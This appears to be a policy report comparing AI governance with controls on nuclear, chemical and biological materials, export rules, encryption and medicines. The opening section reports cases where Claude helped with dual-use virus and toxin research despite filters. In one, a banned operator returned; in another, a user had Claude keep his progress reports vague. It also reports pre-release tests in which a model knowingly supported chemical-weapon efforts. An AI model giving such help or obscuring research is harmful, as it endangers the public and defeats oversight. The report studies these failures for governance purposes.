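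In the first case, in May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better, and a military institute was to host it. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists and banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's research papers. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters restricted him to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

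Claude did more in the third case. In about an hour, it drafted an entire grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned toxins, mostly with a medical purpose. The filters let most of that work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were specialists looking for new compounds. One of them asked Claude to keep his progress reports vague about what he was studying.

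These cases support the view that AI saves experts time on relevant research, but they are much weaker evidence that the scientists were working on weapons. Using Claude from their locations already broke Anthropic's rules, so the scientists may have been secretive only because they wanted a good model. Scientists elsewhere do similar research to prepare for natural outbreaks. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

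Scientists can work on a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If its junior staff had used a chatbot, their questions would have been sincere and would have looked sincere. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably tell good intentions from bad in advanced biology, and that filtering must be combined with information about who the user is.

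### Chemical weapons

Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology. No public trial seems to have compared how novices do on a chemistry task with and without AI, and the existing reports cover other topics. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) describes pre-release tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 knowingly supported efforts towards a chemical weapon, although Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe as very low. The finding concerns the model's willingness to help, not whether its help would have been useful.

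Chan and colleagues mention a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected towards harmful compounds. Within hours it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new. This alarmed many chemists, but turning a candidate into a weapon takes much more work, and a terrorist group that struggles to make and use existing poisons has little need for new ones. Chan and colleagues also describe AI systems that have planned and run ordinary chemical syntheses on automated equipment, which may matter more to such a group.

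The lack of evidence on chemical weapons is worrying because they are the weapons with which a terrorist group has come closest to mass murder. Danzig and colleagues concluded that Aum found chemical weapons more accessible than biological ones, and the record of deaths it caused supports that conclusion. If the knowledge and skill barriers were lower to begin with, modest help might get a competent group past them. AI may also add little, because the remaining obstacles are mostly materials, safety and delivery. Anthropic's thresholds cover both kinds of weapon, but the public trials provide very little evidence about chemical ones.

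## How controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials work

AI can't supply the materials for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and governments have been trying to control access to them since the 1950s. Much of this control is ordinary administration, like the rules for a pharmacy that sells strong painkillers. The law lists the drugs, customers need a prescription, the pharmacist keeps a register, and an inspector can check the register against the stock. A pharmacist who breaks the rules can lose their licence or go to prison. Control regimes for weapons materials use the same five elements: lists, permissions, records, inspections and penalties. Few regimes have all five at full strength, and many of their failures come from the weak or missing ones.

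### Nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let the five states that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them but required them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, with technical help, as long as they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they weren't using it to build weapons. According to NTI, an American security organisation, these members must open all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities to inspection.

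Nuclear inspectors rely mainly on material accounting. A state reports how much nuclear material it has, where it is and when it moves. If a plant starts the year with 100 containers, receives 50 and ships out 60, it should have 90 left. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count the containers, measure their contents independently, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. They also install cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved or opened anything between visits.

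Inspectors check material more often if someone could quickly turn it into a weapon. For highly enriched material, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. It carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

Accounting can't reveal material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. This led to the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. According to the IAEA, it lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and in some cases with two hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples beyond declared sites and ask about research and exports of sensitive equipment.

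The IAEA can't punish a state that breaks the rules. It reports to a board of 35 countries, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Only the Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force, and each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto there.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea built a bomb after joining. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also discouraged some countries from building one, so it is hard to say how much the treaty achieved by itself. Accounting for nuclear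 material clearly proved useful in South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons around the time it joined in 1991. Inspectors went through years of operating records to check that the country had declared all the material it had made.

Iran is the hardest current case for these controls. An exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA later concluded that Iran had run a structured, undeclared programme until the early 2000s. Sanctions led to a 2015 deal that limited Iran's activities and expanded inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined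 the bombing.

Inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Before the attacks, they knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that inspectors should check such material every month but have not seen it since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports Western governments' complaint that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has lost "continuity of knowledge" about the stock. Even if inspectors return, they will have to work out what happened to it over at least a year and a half.

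Iran argues that monitoring of its nuclear facilities can't resume while the United States threatens to attack them. Inspection depends on the state's consent, and a government that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide what it has left, even if it isn't building a weapon.

The wider bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in exchange for progress on disarmament, is also under strain. In May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, for the third time in a row. The dispute over Iran was a major reason, but *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also describes how the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals, which gives the other states grounds to feel cheated.

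### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Unlike the NPT, it applies the same ban to all of them. They may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they comply.

The chemical industry makes many dangerous substances for legitimate purposes. The convention therefore divides the chemicals that need checking into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as substances developed as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities.

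Companies tell their government what they make, and the government sends declarations to the OPCW. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), a plant must declare its activities only above a certain quantity, which depends on the type of chemical, and the threshold for inspection is generally ten times higher. These thresholds spare small users most of the burden, but they also mean that routine inspections are designed to catch state programmes and diversion from industry. They are unlikely to find someone working on a small scale in a rented building.

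A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory. Inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. The state can still protect unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), inspectors can send samples to a network of outside laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to stay in it. On paper, this is one of the strongest inspection powers in any arms treaty, but no state used it in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing and could provoke a counter-accusation.

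#### Banning a purpose

The convention's schedules only identify chemicals for checking, as the treaty text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre states for precursors, the ingredients of weapons. The ban covers every toxic chemical and precursor, listed or not, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the *general-purpose criterion*. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, farming, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. For example, a laboratory may keep a few grams of a poison to test gas masks, but it would struggle to justify ten tonnes for that purpose.

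The general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention covers poisons used as weapons, however they are released and however new they are. Earlier rules were narrower. Before the First World War, European states outlawed poison gas only when projectiles released it. Germany's first large-scale gas attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically allowed because it used canisters, according to Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy. The agent was not on any of the convention's schedules, but the convention already banned it as a weapon. Members added it and related chemicals to Schedule 1 the following year so that the rules on declarations and inspections would also apply.

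The criterion is hard to apply in practice because inspectors can't observe intentions and have to infer a purpose from quantities, equipment and records. The convention therefore needs both the broad ban, which covers new chemicals, and the narrower schedules, which give inspectors something definite to check.

#### Syria and the end of the declared stockpiles

The convention's greatest success came in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that members had declared. By then, members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under OPCW supervision.

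Syria showed the limits of the system. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve-agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up a large declared stockpile. But it kept using chemical weapons and obstructed investigators. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia, its ally, protected it with vetoes in the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues treat this as a failure of enforcement. Investigators had plenty of evidence, but the Security Council, which had the power to act on it, was divided.

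Lamberth and Scharre argue that the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) succeeded because states most readily give up weapons of little military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states find them too useful to abandon. If this is right, strong inspections helped the CWC work, but governments accepted the inspections partly because they had little to lose. The argument doesn't apply to terrorists, who may want a weapon that armies consider useless.

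### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons. Like the CWC, it defines what is banned by purpose, so members may not develop, make or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Members are supposed to submit annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks, but the convention has no inspectors to check them on site. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff in its support unit. A member that suspects a breach can consult the others or complain to the Security Council.

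This weakness has several causes. When Britain proposed the treaty in the late 1960s, it thought verification was technically impossible. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, so it had less reason to insist on inspections. The materials are also hard to account for because living organisms multiply, so a stock that matches the records today may not match them tomorrow. And vaccine makers use much the same equipment as a weapons programme.

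Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected that the protocol would expose companies' secrets and would still let violators hide work in legitimate facilities that nobody had to declare. These objections conflict, because inspections thorough enough to find hidden work would also have exposed more secrets, and the American biotechnology industry had more to lose than most.

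The worst known breach of the convention began almost as soon as states had signed it. From 1973 the Soviet Union built up its secret programme, Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and another in 1992. The lack of inspections made this deception much easier, though inspectors might still have missed some of it because Biopreparat also did genuine civilian work.

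CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, observes that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many commentators feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. By making these weapons illegitimate, the treaty gives governments a reason to hide any programme, and secrecy makes a programme more expensive and keeps it smaller. The weapons' military drawbacks may have mattered just as much.

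Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began a new effort to strengthen it in 2022. Their working group holds its last scheduled session from 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the group had agreed on most of its draft text by August, but that an Italian ambassador warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". A deal would not itself introduce inspections, because the draft's passages on verification concern what future talks should cover. The United States has proposed using AI to help verify compliance, but according to CBW Events' December 2025 account, many details were unresolved when it hosted a discussion of the idea.

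### Exports and Resolution 1540

The treaties leave governments to decide which exports to license. Supplier groups try to make those decisions consistent, so that a buyer turned away by one country can't go to another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 member governments agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them, which each government applies through its own licences.

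In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that its members should supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. The five recognised nuclear powers were exempt. The rule gave countries outside the NPT a commercial reason to accept inspections. But in 2008 the group also exempted India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. The United States wanted closer relations with India and pressed the other members to agree. The group's rules are not legally binding, so they depend on the continued support of its most powerful members.

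The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological goods. Governments formed it in 1985, after finding that Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients and equipment from Western companies. Its more than 40 members now use common lists of controlled goods and tell one another when they refuse an export. These measures have largely closed the gaps between members' export laws, which Iraq had exploited. They did not stop Aum Shinrikyo's chemical attacks. Japan had belonged to the group from the start, but the sect could buy much of what it needed inside the country, where export licences don't apply.

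A third group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and other dual-use technology. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its membership to block updates to the control lists, according to Wasil and colleagues. The arrangement requires unanimity and has no procedure for expelling a member, so other governments have had to coordinate new controls outside it.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, exposed another gap by running a private smuggling network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. After governments broke it up, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution requires every UN member to make it illegal for *non-state actors*, meaning people and groups that act without a government's authority, to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also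 secure and account for related materials, police their borders and control exports.

The resolution has the considerable advantage of binding countries that never joined the treaties. Nearly every member of the UN has reported at least once on what it has done, and many have passed new laws. However, the committee that reviews these reports has no power to inspect or punish, and some countries have good laws but few trained officials to enforce them. The resolution can also do little where a government has lost control. UN and OPCW investigators found that the Islamic State, which held territory where no government could inspect a factory or arrest a chemist, used a chemical weapon in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015.

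### Vetting laboratory staff

In the United States, people who work with the most dangerous germs and toxins need the government's approval. Larry Wayne Harris helped prompt these rules in 1995 by ordering samples of a deadly bacterium by post. Owning the samples was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying to get them. Congress responded with rules on transfers in 1996 and added much stricter ones after the anthrax letter attacks of 2001.

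Under the Federal Select Agent Program, officials keep a list of dangerous agents and toxins. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them above exempt amounts, and it may send them only to another registered laboratory. It must keep records of its stock and of who had access to it, and federal inspectors visit. The FBI checks each person who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records. The law bars several groups, including people convicted of a serious crime and people the authorities reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism. For the most dangerous agents, laboratories must also assess whether staff are suitable and keep watching for warning signs.

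A stranger with a forged letterhead would have much more trouble today than Harris did. Insiders are harder to stop. Bruce Ivins, the government researcher blamed for the 2001 attacks, killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The current checks began after the attacks, but he kept working with dangerous germs for years under them. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his history of mental illness should have disqualified him from the start. A records check finds only what somebody has recorded, and colleagues may hesitate to report a respected scientist.

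### Explosives precursors

Police are far more likely to encounter a homemade bomb than a biological weapon. Bomb ingredients, known as explosives precursors, include chemicals with ordinary uses in homes, farms and workshops. Governments can't keep all of them in guarded buildings, so the European Union regulates how shops and websites sell them.

The EU's current rules on explosives precursors have applied since February 2021. Members of the public may not buy or possess certain precursors above set concentrations, but countries can license people with a legitimate need to obtain some of them. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) explains that officials considering an application must look at the applicant's background, including criminal convictions, and at whether a weaker product would do. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Legislation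 on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) listed 17 European countries with a complete ban on public access and eight with some form of licensing.

Businesses can still buy restricted precursors, but they must prove who they are, describe their trade and say what they want the chemical for. The seller checks whether the answers are consistent and keeps the information for 18 months. The seller must also report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours, even if it refused the sale. The reporting duty covers more chemicals than the ban does, including some that anyone may buy.

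The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) also requires online marketplaces to detect and report suspicious transactions, but not to monitor everything their users do. Marketplaces with reasonable procedures aren't liable under its rules if they miss a suspicious transaction. The teenager who bombed a London underground train at Parsons Green in 2017 had bought one of the bomb's ingredients online.

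The EU restricted explosives precursors in 2013, and the amount on public sale fell afterwards, according to European Sources Online. But terrorists still used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. When the EU replaced the law in 2019, it conceded that the old one had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". National rules had varied widely, and some countries had only required sellers to register buyers. The European Commission is now evaluating the 2019 law. A fall in bombings would not by itself prove that the law works, because many terrorists have switched to knives and vehicles for other reasons.

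Reports from sellers can stop a plot even when the purchase is legal. In 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. Investigators found that he was planning a bombing and had already obtained other ingredients, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. The supplier only had to notice that a private individual was ordering something unusual.

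### Which rules reach criminals

A treaty can usually affect a terrorist only if his government turns it into national law. Japan, for example, signed the CWC in 1993 but had no specific law against making nerve agents until after Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Police had found traces of a nerve agent near the sect's compound months earlier, and the lack of such a law was one obstacle to acting on this evidence.

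Australia applies the same treaty to individuals through its own law. Under legislation published by the Australian Government (2014), companies and people need a permit to produce scheduled chemicals. It is an offence to work without a permit, break its conditions, give false information or interfere with monitoring equipment. OPCW inspectors check whether Australia is meeting its treaty obligations, while Australian officials and courts deal with anyone in the country who breaks the law.

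| Regime | Who has to comply | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | States | IAEA | Referral to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States, and people through national law | OPCW and national officials | Loss of treaty rights, sanctions, prosecution |
| Biological Weapons Convention | States, and people through national law | No international inspectors | Complaint to the Security Council, prosecution |
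| Supplier groups | Governments by choice, exporters by national law | National licensing offices | Prosecution of the exporter |
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | A UN committee that reviews reports | Political pressure on the state |
| US select agent rules | Laboratories and their staff | Federal inspectors and the FBI | Loss of access, fines, prison |
| EU precursor rules | Sellers and buyers | Sellers and national inspectors | Refused sale, police inquiry, national penalties |

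The treaties still matter for crime, because a state without a weapons programme has no stockpile for terrorists to steal and no weapons scientists for them to recruit. But licences, vetting and sales rules apply when a criminal tries to get something he needs, and they can expose him before he hurts anyone. If a bomber has to make three separate purchases, and each seller has a 20 per cent chance of noticing and reporting him, the chance that at least one does is about 49 per cent. With a single purchase, it would be 20 per cent.

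These rules work best when the dangerous item is unusual and few people have a good reason to want it. Staff at a registered laboratory know everyone who may open its freezer, while a hardware shop may serve hundreds of strangers a day. The rules don't restrict anything a person needs to attack a crowd with a kitchen knife or a car, commit fraud, or hack a computer.

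## How AI models differ from controlled materials

Every control on dangerous materials depends on some property of the material. Counting uranium containers is informative, for example, because nobody can duplicate one. Whether AI has the same properties depends on which part of AI a government tries to control.

### Chips, weights, access and outputs

Developers train a frontier model on specialised *chips*, often tens of thousands of them connected in a data centre. Training produces the *weights*, the parameters that make up the finished model. Customers of a hosted model buy *access* to it and receive *outputs*, such as an explanation or a computer program, but never the weights. A government could try to control any of these four things.

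In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) compare training a model with enriching uranium. A chip is like a centrifuge, a data centre is like an enrichment plant, and the finished model is like the enriched uranium. The comparison fits access and outputs less well. Buying access is a little like buying electricity from a nuclear power station, but unlike electricity, which cannot be made into a bomb, a model's answer may be dangerous in itself.

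### Why chips resemble uranium

Supplier groups and export licences work best when a material is scarce and comes from few places. By that measure, AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips produced under contract in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing the main type of data-centre AI chip.

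The comparison makes chips look somewhat easier to control than they are, because it sets the narrowest steps of one supply chain against the full range of goods in another. But a sole supplier is enough to create a *chokepoint*, a step that harmful users must pass through and that few suppliers control. The key companies are also concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A chip regime could therefore start with five governments, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48. China is trying to build its own supply chain, which Belfield expected to take years if not decades.

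Inspectors need something they can see, and large-scale training is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide were as big as the one used to train GPT-4. Belfield projected that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Few companies could pay for that, so regulators might have to watch only five to ten.

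Chip controls could also leave most computing alone, since Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. These chips are hard to stockpile because a developer who can't buy the next generation soon falls behind. Belfield agrees with critics that a finished AI model is intangible software, but replies that the process of making it is not.

Chips still lack some of the properties that make uranium easier to control. They aren't radioactive, so border guards have more trouble finding them and inspectors can't use radiation to check what a site has been doing. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models it trains or runs. A small number of chips isn't suspicious either. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that several American universities own 100 to 300 top-end chips for ordinary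 research. It argues that a good regime would track where chips accumulate and what people do with them, which needs features that chips did not yet have at the time.

The case for controlling chips also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better methods reduced the computing needed, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to eventually put each capability within reach of smaller developers. On their account, chip controls may do more to delay a capability's spread than to prevent it, and governments would have to use the delay to prepare defences.

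### Why a finished model doesn't

Material accounting doesn't work for things that people can copy. If a thief copies a model's weights, the company still has them, so nothing is missing from the count.

Nuclear secrets have leaked, most famously from the wartime American bomb project to the Soviet Union, but a bomb design is of little use to someone who has no bomb material. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, because weights are the finished product and running them takes far less computing than training them. Someone who downloads a model avoids controls on the supply of chips almost entirely. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company met the security standard set by RAND, an American research organisation, for stopping crime syndicates and disloyal staff from stealing weights.

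Control lists for materials depend on being able to tell dangerous items from harmless ones. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that this is possible for nuclear technology, since a country can run power stations without making bomb-grade material. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can keep enriching it until it is fit for weapons, but inspectors can measure the level of enrichment. No comparable measurement separates a peaceful AI model from a harmful one, because a model may give a nursing student and an attacker the same explanation of how a disease spreads.

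The size of a chemical stock can reveal its purpose, but a hospital and a criminal would each need only one copy of an AI model. The closest AI equivalent to a dangerous quantity of material is the number of calculations used to train a model. Several governments set the threshold for extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ calculations, and Belfield describes such thresholds as a proxy for capability and risk. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material is a better guide to danger, because the physics of a bomb doesn't change from year to year.

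A threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations could miss dangerous models as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ calculations, and better methods halve the requirement every year. Three years later, a developer could reproduce the ability with 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold, and attract no extra scrutiny. A small model built for biology might be below the threshold from the start. In January 2025 the US government added the weights of models above 10²⁶ to its export-control list, but the rule exempted most of them, as *The open weight paradox* recounts, and the government withdrew it that May.

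Who owns the technology matters because treaties bind states. Governments own every nuclear weapon, while Klyman and Piliero cite a count of 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Treaties can still reach private companies through national law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The many individuals who hold copies of open-weight models are harder to reach, because they have no licence to lose and nobody knows who they all are.

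Lists also need to stay current. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) names the speed of AI's spread as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology. American law requires officials to review the list of dangerous germs and toxins at least every two years, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls on computing at least once a year. Even a yearly review may be too slow for a list of AI models, because companies release new ones so often.

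Licensing and vetting are practical for dangerous germs because few people need to work with them, whereas very many people use general-purpose AI. If one user in a million planned a serious crime, a rule that applied to everyone would burden 999,999 people for each one it might stop. A rule covering only a narrow ability that few people need for their work, such as designing changes to viruses, would burden far fewer people for each one it might stop.

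### What the analogy is good for

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study of military agreements from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that control is more feasible when the limits are clear, states can comply, they can check on one another, and few countries have to agree. A limit on large clusters of chips could meet all four conditions reasonably well. A ban on "dangerous models" would lack a clear limit, and once the weights were public it would fail the other three conditions too.

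*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons don't require the two technologies to be alike. Some are warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the reviewed works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could make the same complaint about a chip regime run by the United States and its allies.

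According to other works in Hatz's review, nuclear controls followed Hiroshima, which left little doubt about the danger. Governments have no such shared experience with AI, and the evidence on fraud, terrorism and biological weapons is too mixed to be as convincing.

### Access and outputs

A company that sells access to its model has more control over it than a uranium exporter has over uranium, because the company can cut off its customers at any time, while no country could recall all the nuclear fuel it had ever sold. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everyone, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude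 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

A company can cut off access to an AI model it hosts, but export law fits such access poorly. Export rules cover things that leave a country or technology that someone reveals to a foreigner, and a customer who sends Claude a question never sees its weights or code. *Harvard Law Review* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that an export of the model. Cutting off access also achieves less if a rival sells an equally good model or a similar one is free to download.

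Outputs are even harder to control. US law already restricts some technical information about weapons, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of models from four leading US developers. The testers asked only straightforward questions, and every model produced information that an expert thought the law probably covered in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct.

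An expert can take hours to decide whether information is restricted, and the decision depends on the recipient's nationality and location. If a service gave a million technical answers a day and each took two hours to check, checking them all would take 250,000 experts working eight-hour days. *Just Security* concludes that companies can't reliably check answers as they produce them, and that blocking every subject the rules might cover would make the models much less useful. It recommends concentrating on the most sensitive subjects. It also argues that the company offering a hosted model is probably the legal exporter, even if a user tricked the model into answering.

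### The attempt to control encryption

The United States has tried before to treat software as a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government put encryption on its list of munitions during the Cold War, and in the 1990s exporters of strong encryption still needed a licence. Officials argued that strong encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages from American intelligence.

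Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that he needed a licence to export both the program and the academic paper explaining it, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in 1995.

The federal appeals court ruling *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) describes how odd the export rules for encryption software had become. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners might read it. A printed copy needed no licence, but the same text on a floppy disk did, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed copies that were easy to scan. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. If they referred a case to the president,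 there was no deadline, and no court could review the outcome.

A majority of the judges held that these rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The case was less conclusive than people suggest when they credit it, as they often do, with ending encryption controls. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the Constitution protects source code, but it sent the dispute back to a lower court because the rules had changed.

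Commercial pressure probably did as much as the courts to end the controls. By the late 1990s, banks and online shops needed strong encryption, but American software companies had to sell weaker versions abroad while foreign rivals sold strong ones. The controls delayed the spread of good encryption in everyday products, but they also left ordinary users less secure. They did little to stop a determined foreigner from obtaining a program that one student could write.

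This is a discouraging precedent for controlling open-weight models, which are as easy to copy as encryption software and have even more legitimate uses. It is much less relevant to chips or hosted models, because Bernstein didn't need a billion-dollar data centre to write Snuffle, and people ran encryption software on their own computers, where no provider could monitor or disable it.

The legal precedent may not carry over to weights either. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people write source code partly for others to read, while weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't interpret without running the model or analysing it by computer. He therefore argues that publishing weights is not normally speech, with exceptions such as publishing them as a protest. If he is right, the US government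 could restrict a finished model more easily than the research papers that explain how to build one.

EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, disagrees. In June 2026 it argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old limits on encryption. It also repeated a practical objection from the 1990s, that such limits deprive defenders of the best security tools while adversaries use others nearly as good.

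### Prescription medicines

Klyman and Piliero suggest looking beyond weapons to other regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals. Medicines are a promising comparison because most people who want them have a good reason. A drug company must give a regulator evidence from trials before it can sell a new medicine. Doctors decide who gets the riskier medicines and in what dose. After a drug goes on sale, doctors report side effects, and the regulator can withdraw it.

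Much of this could apply to a hosted model. A company could test it before release, offer the riskiest abilities only to suitable users, watch for harm and withdraw the model if necessary. Clinic staff have similar control when they give a medicine themselves, because they can see each dose and stop the treatment. If the company releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run and copy the model without the company being able to see or stop it.

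A regulator approves a medicine for particular conditions, and a trial can measure how well it treats them. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, so testers can't examine them all. When a medicine does harm, it mostly harms the person taking it, so patients usually have a reason to be honest with their doctors, but someone planning a crime has a strong reason to lie about why they want a model's help.

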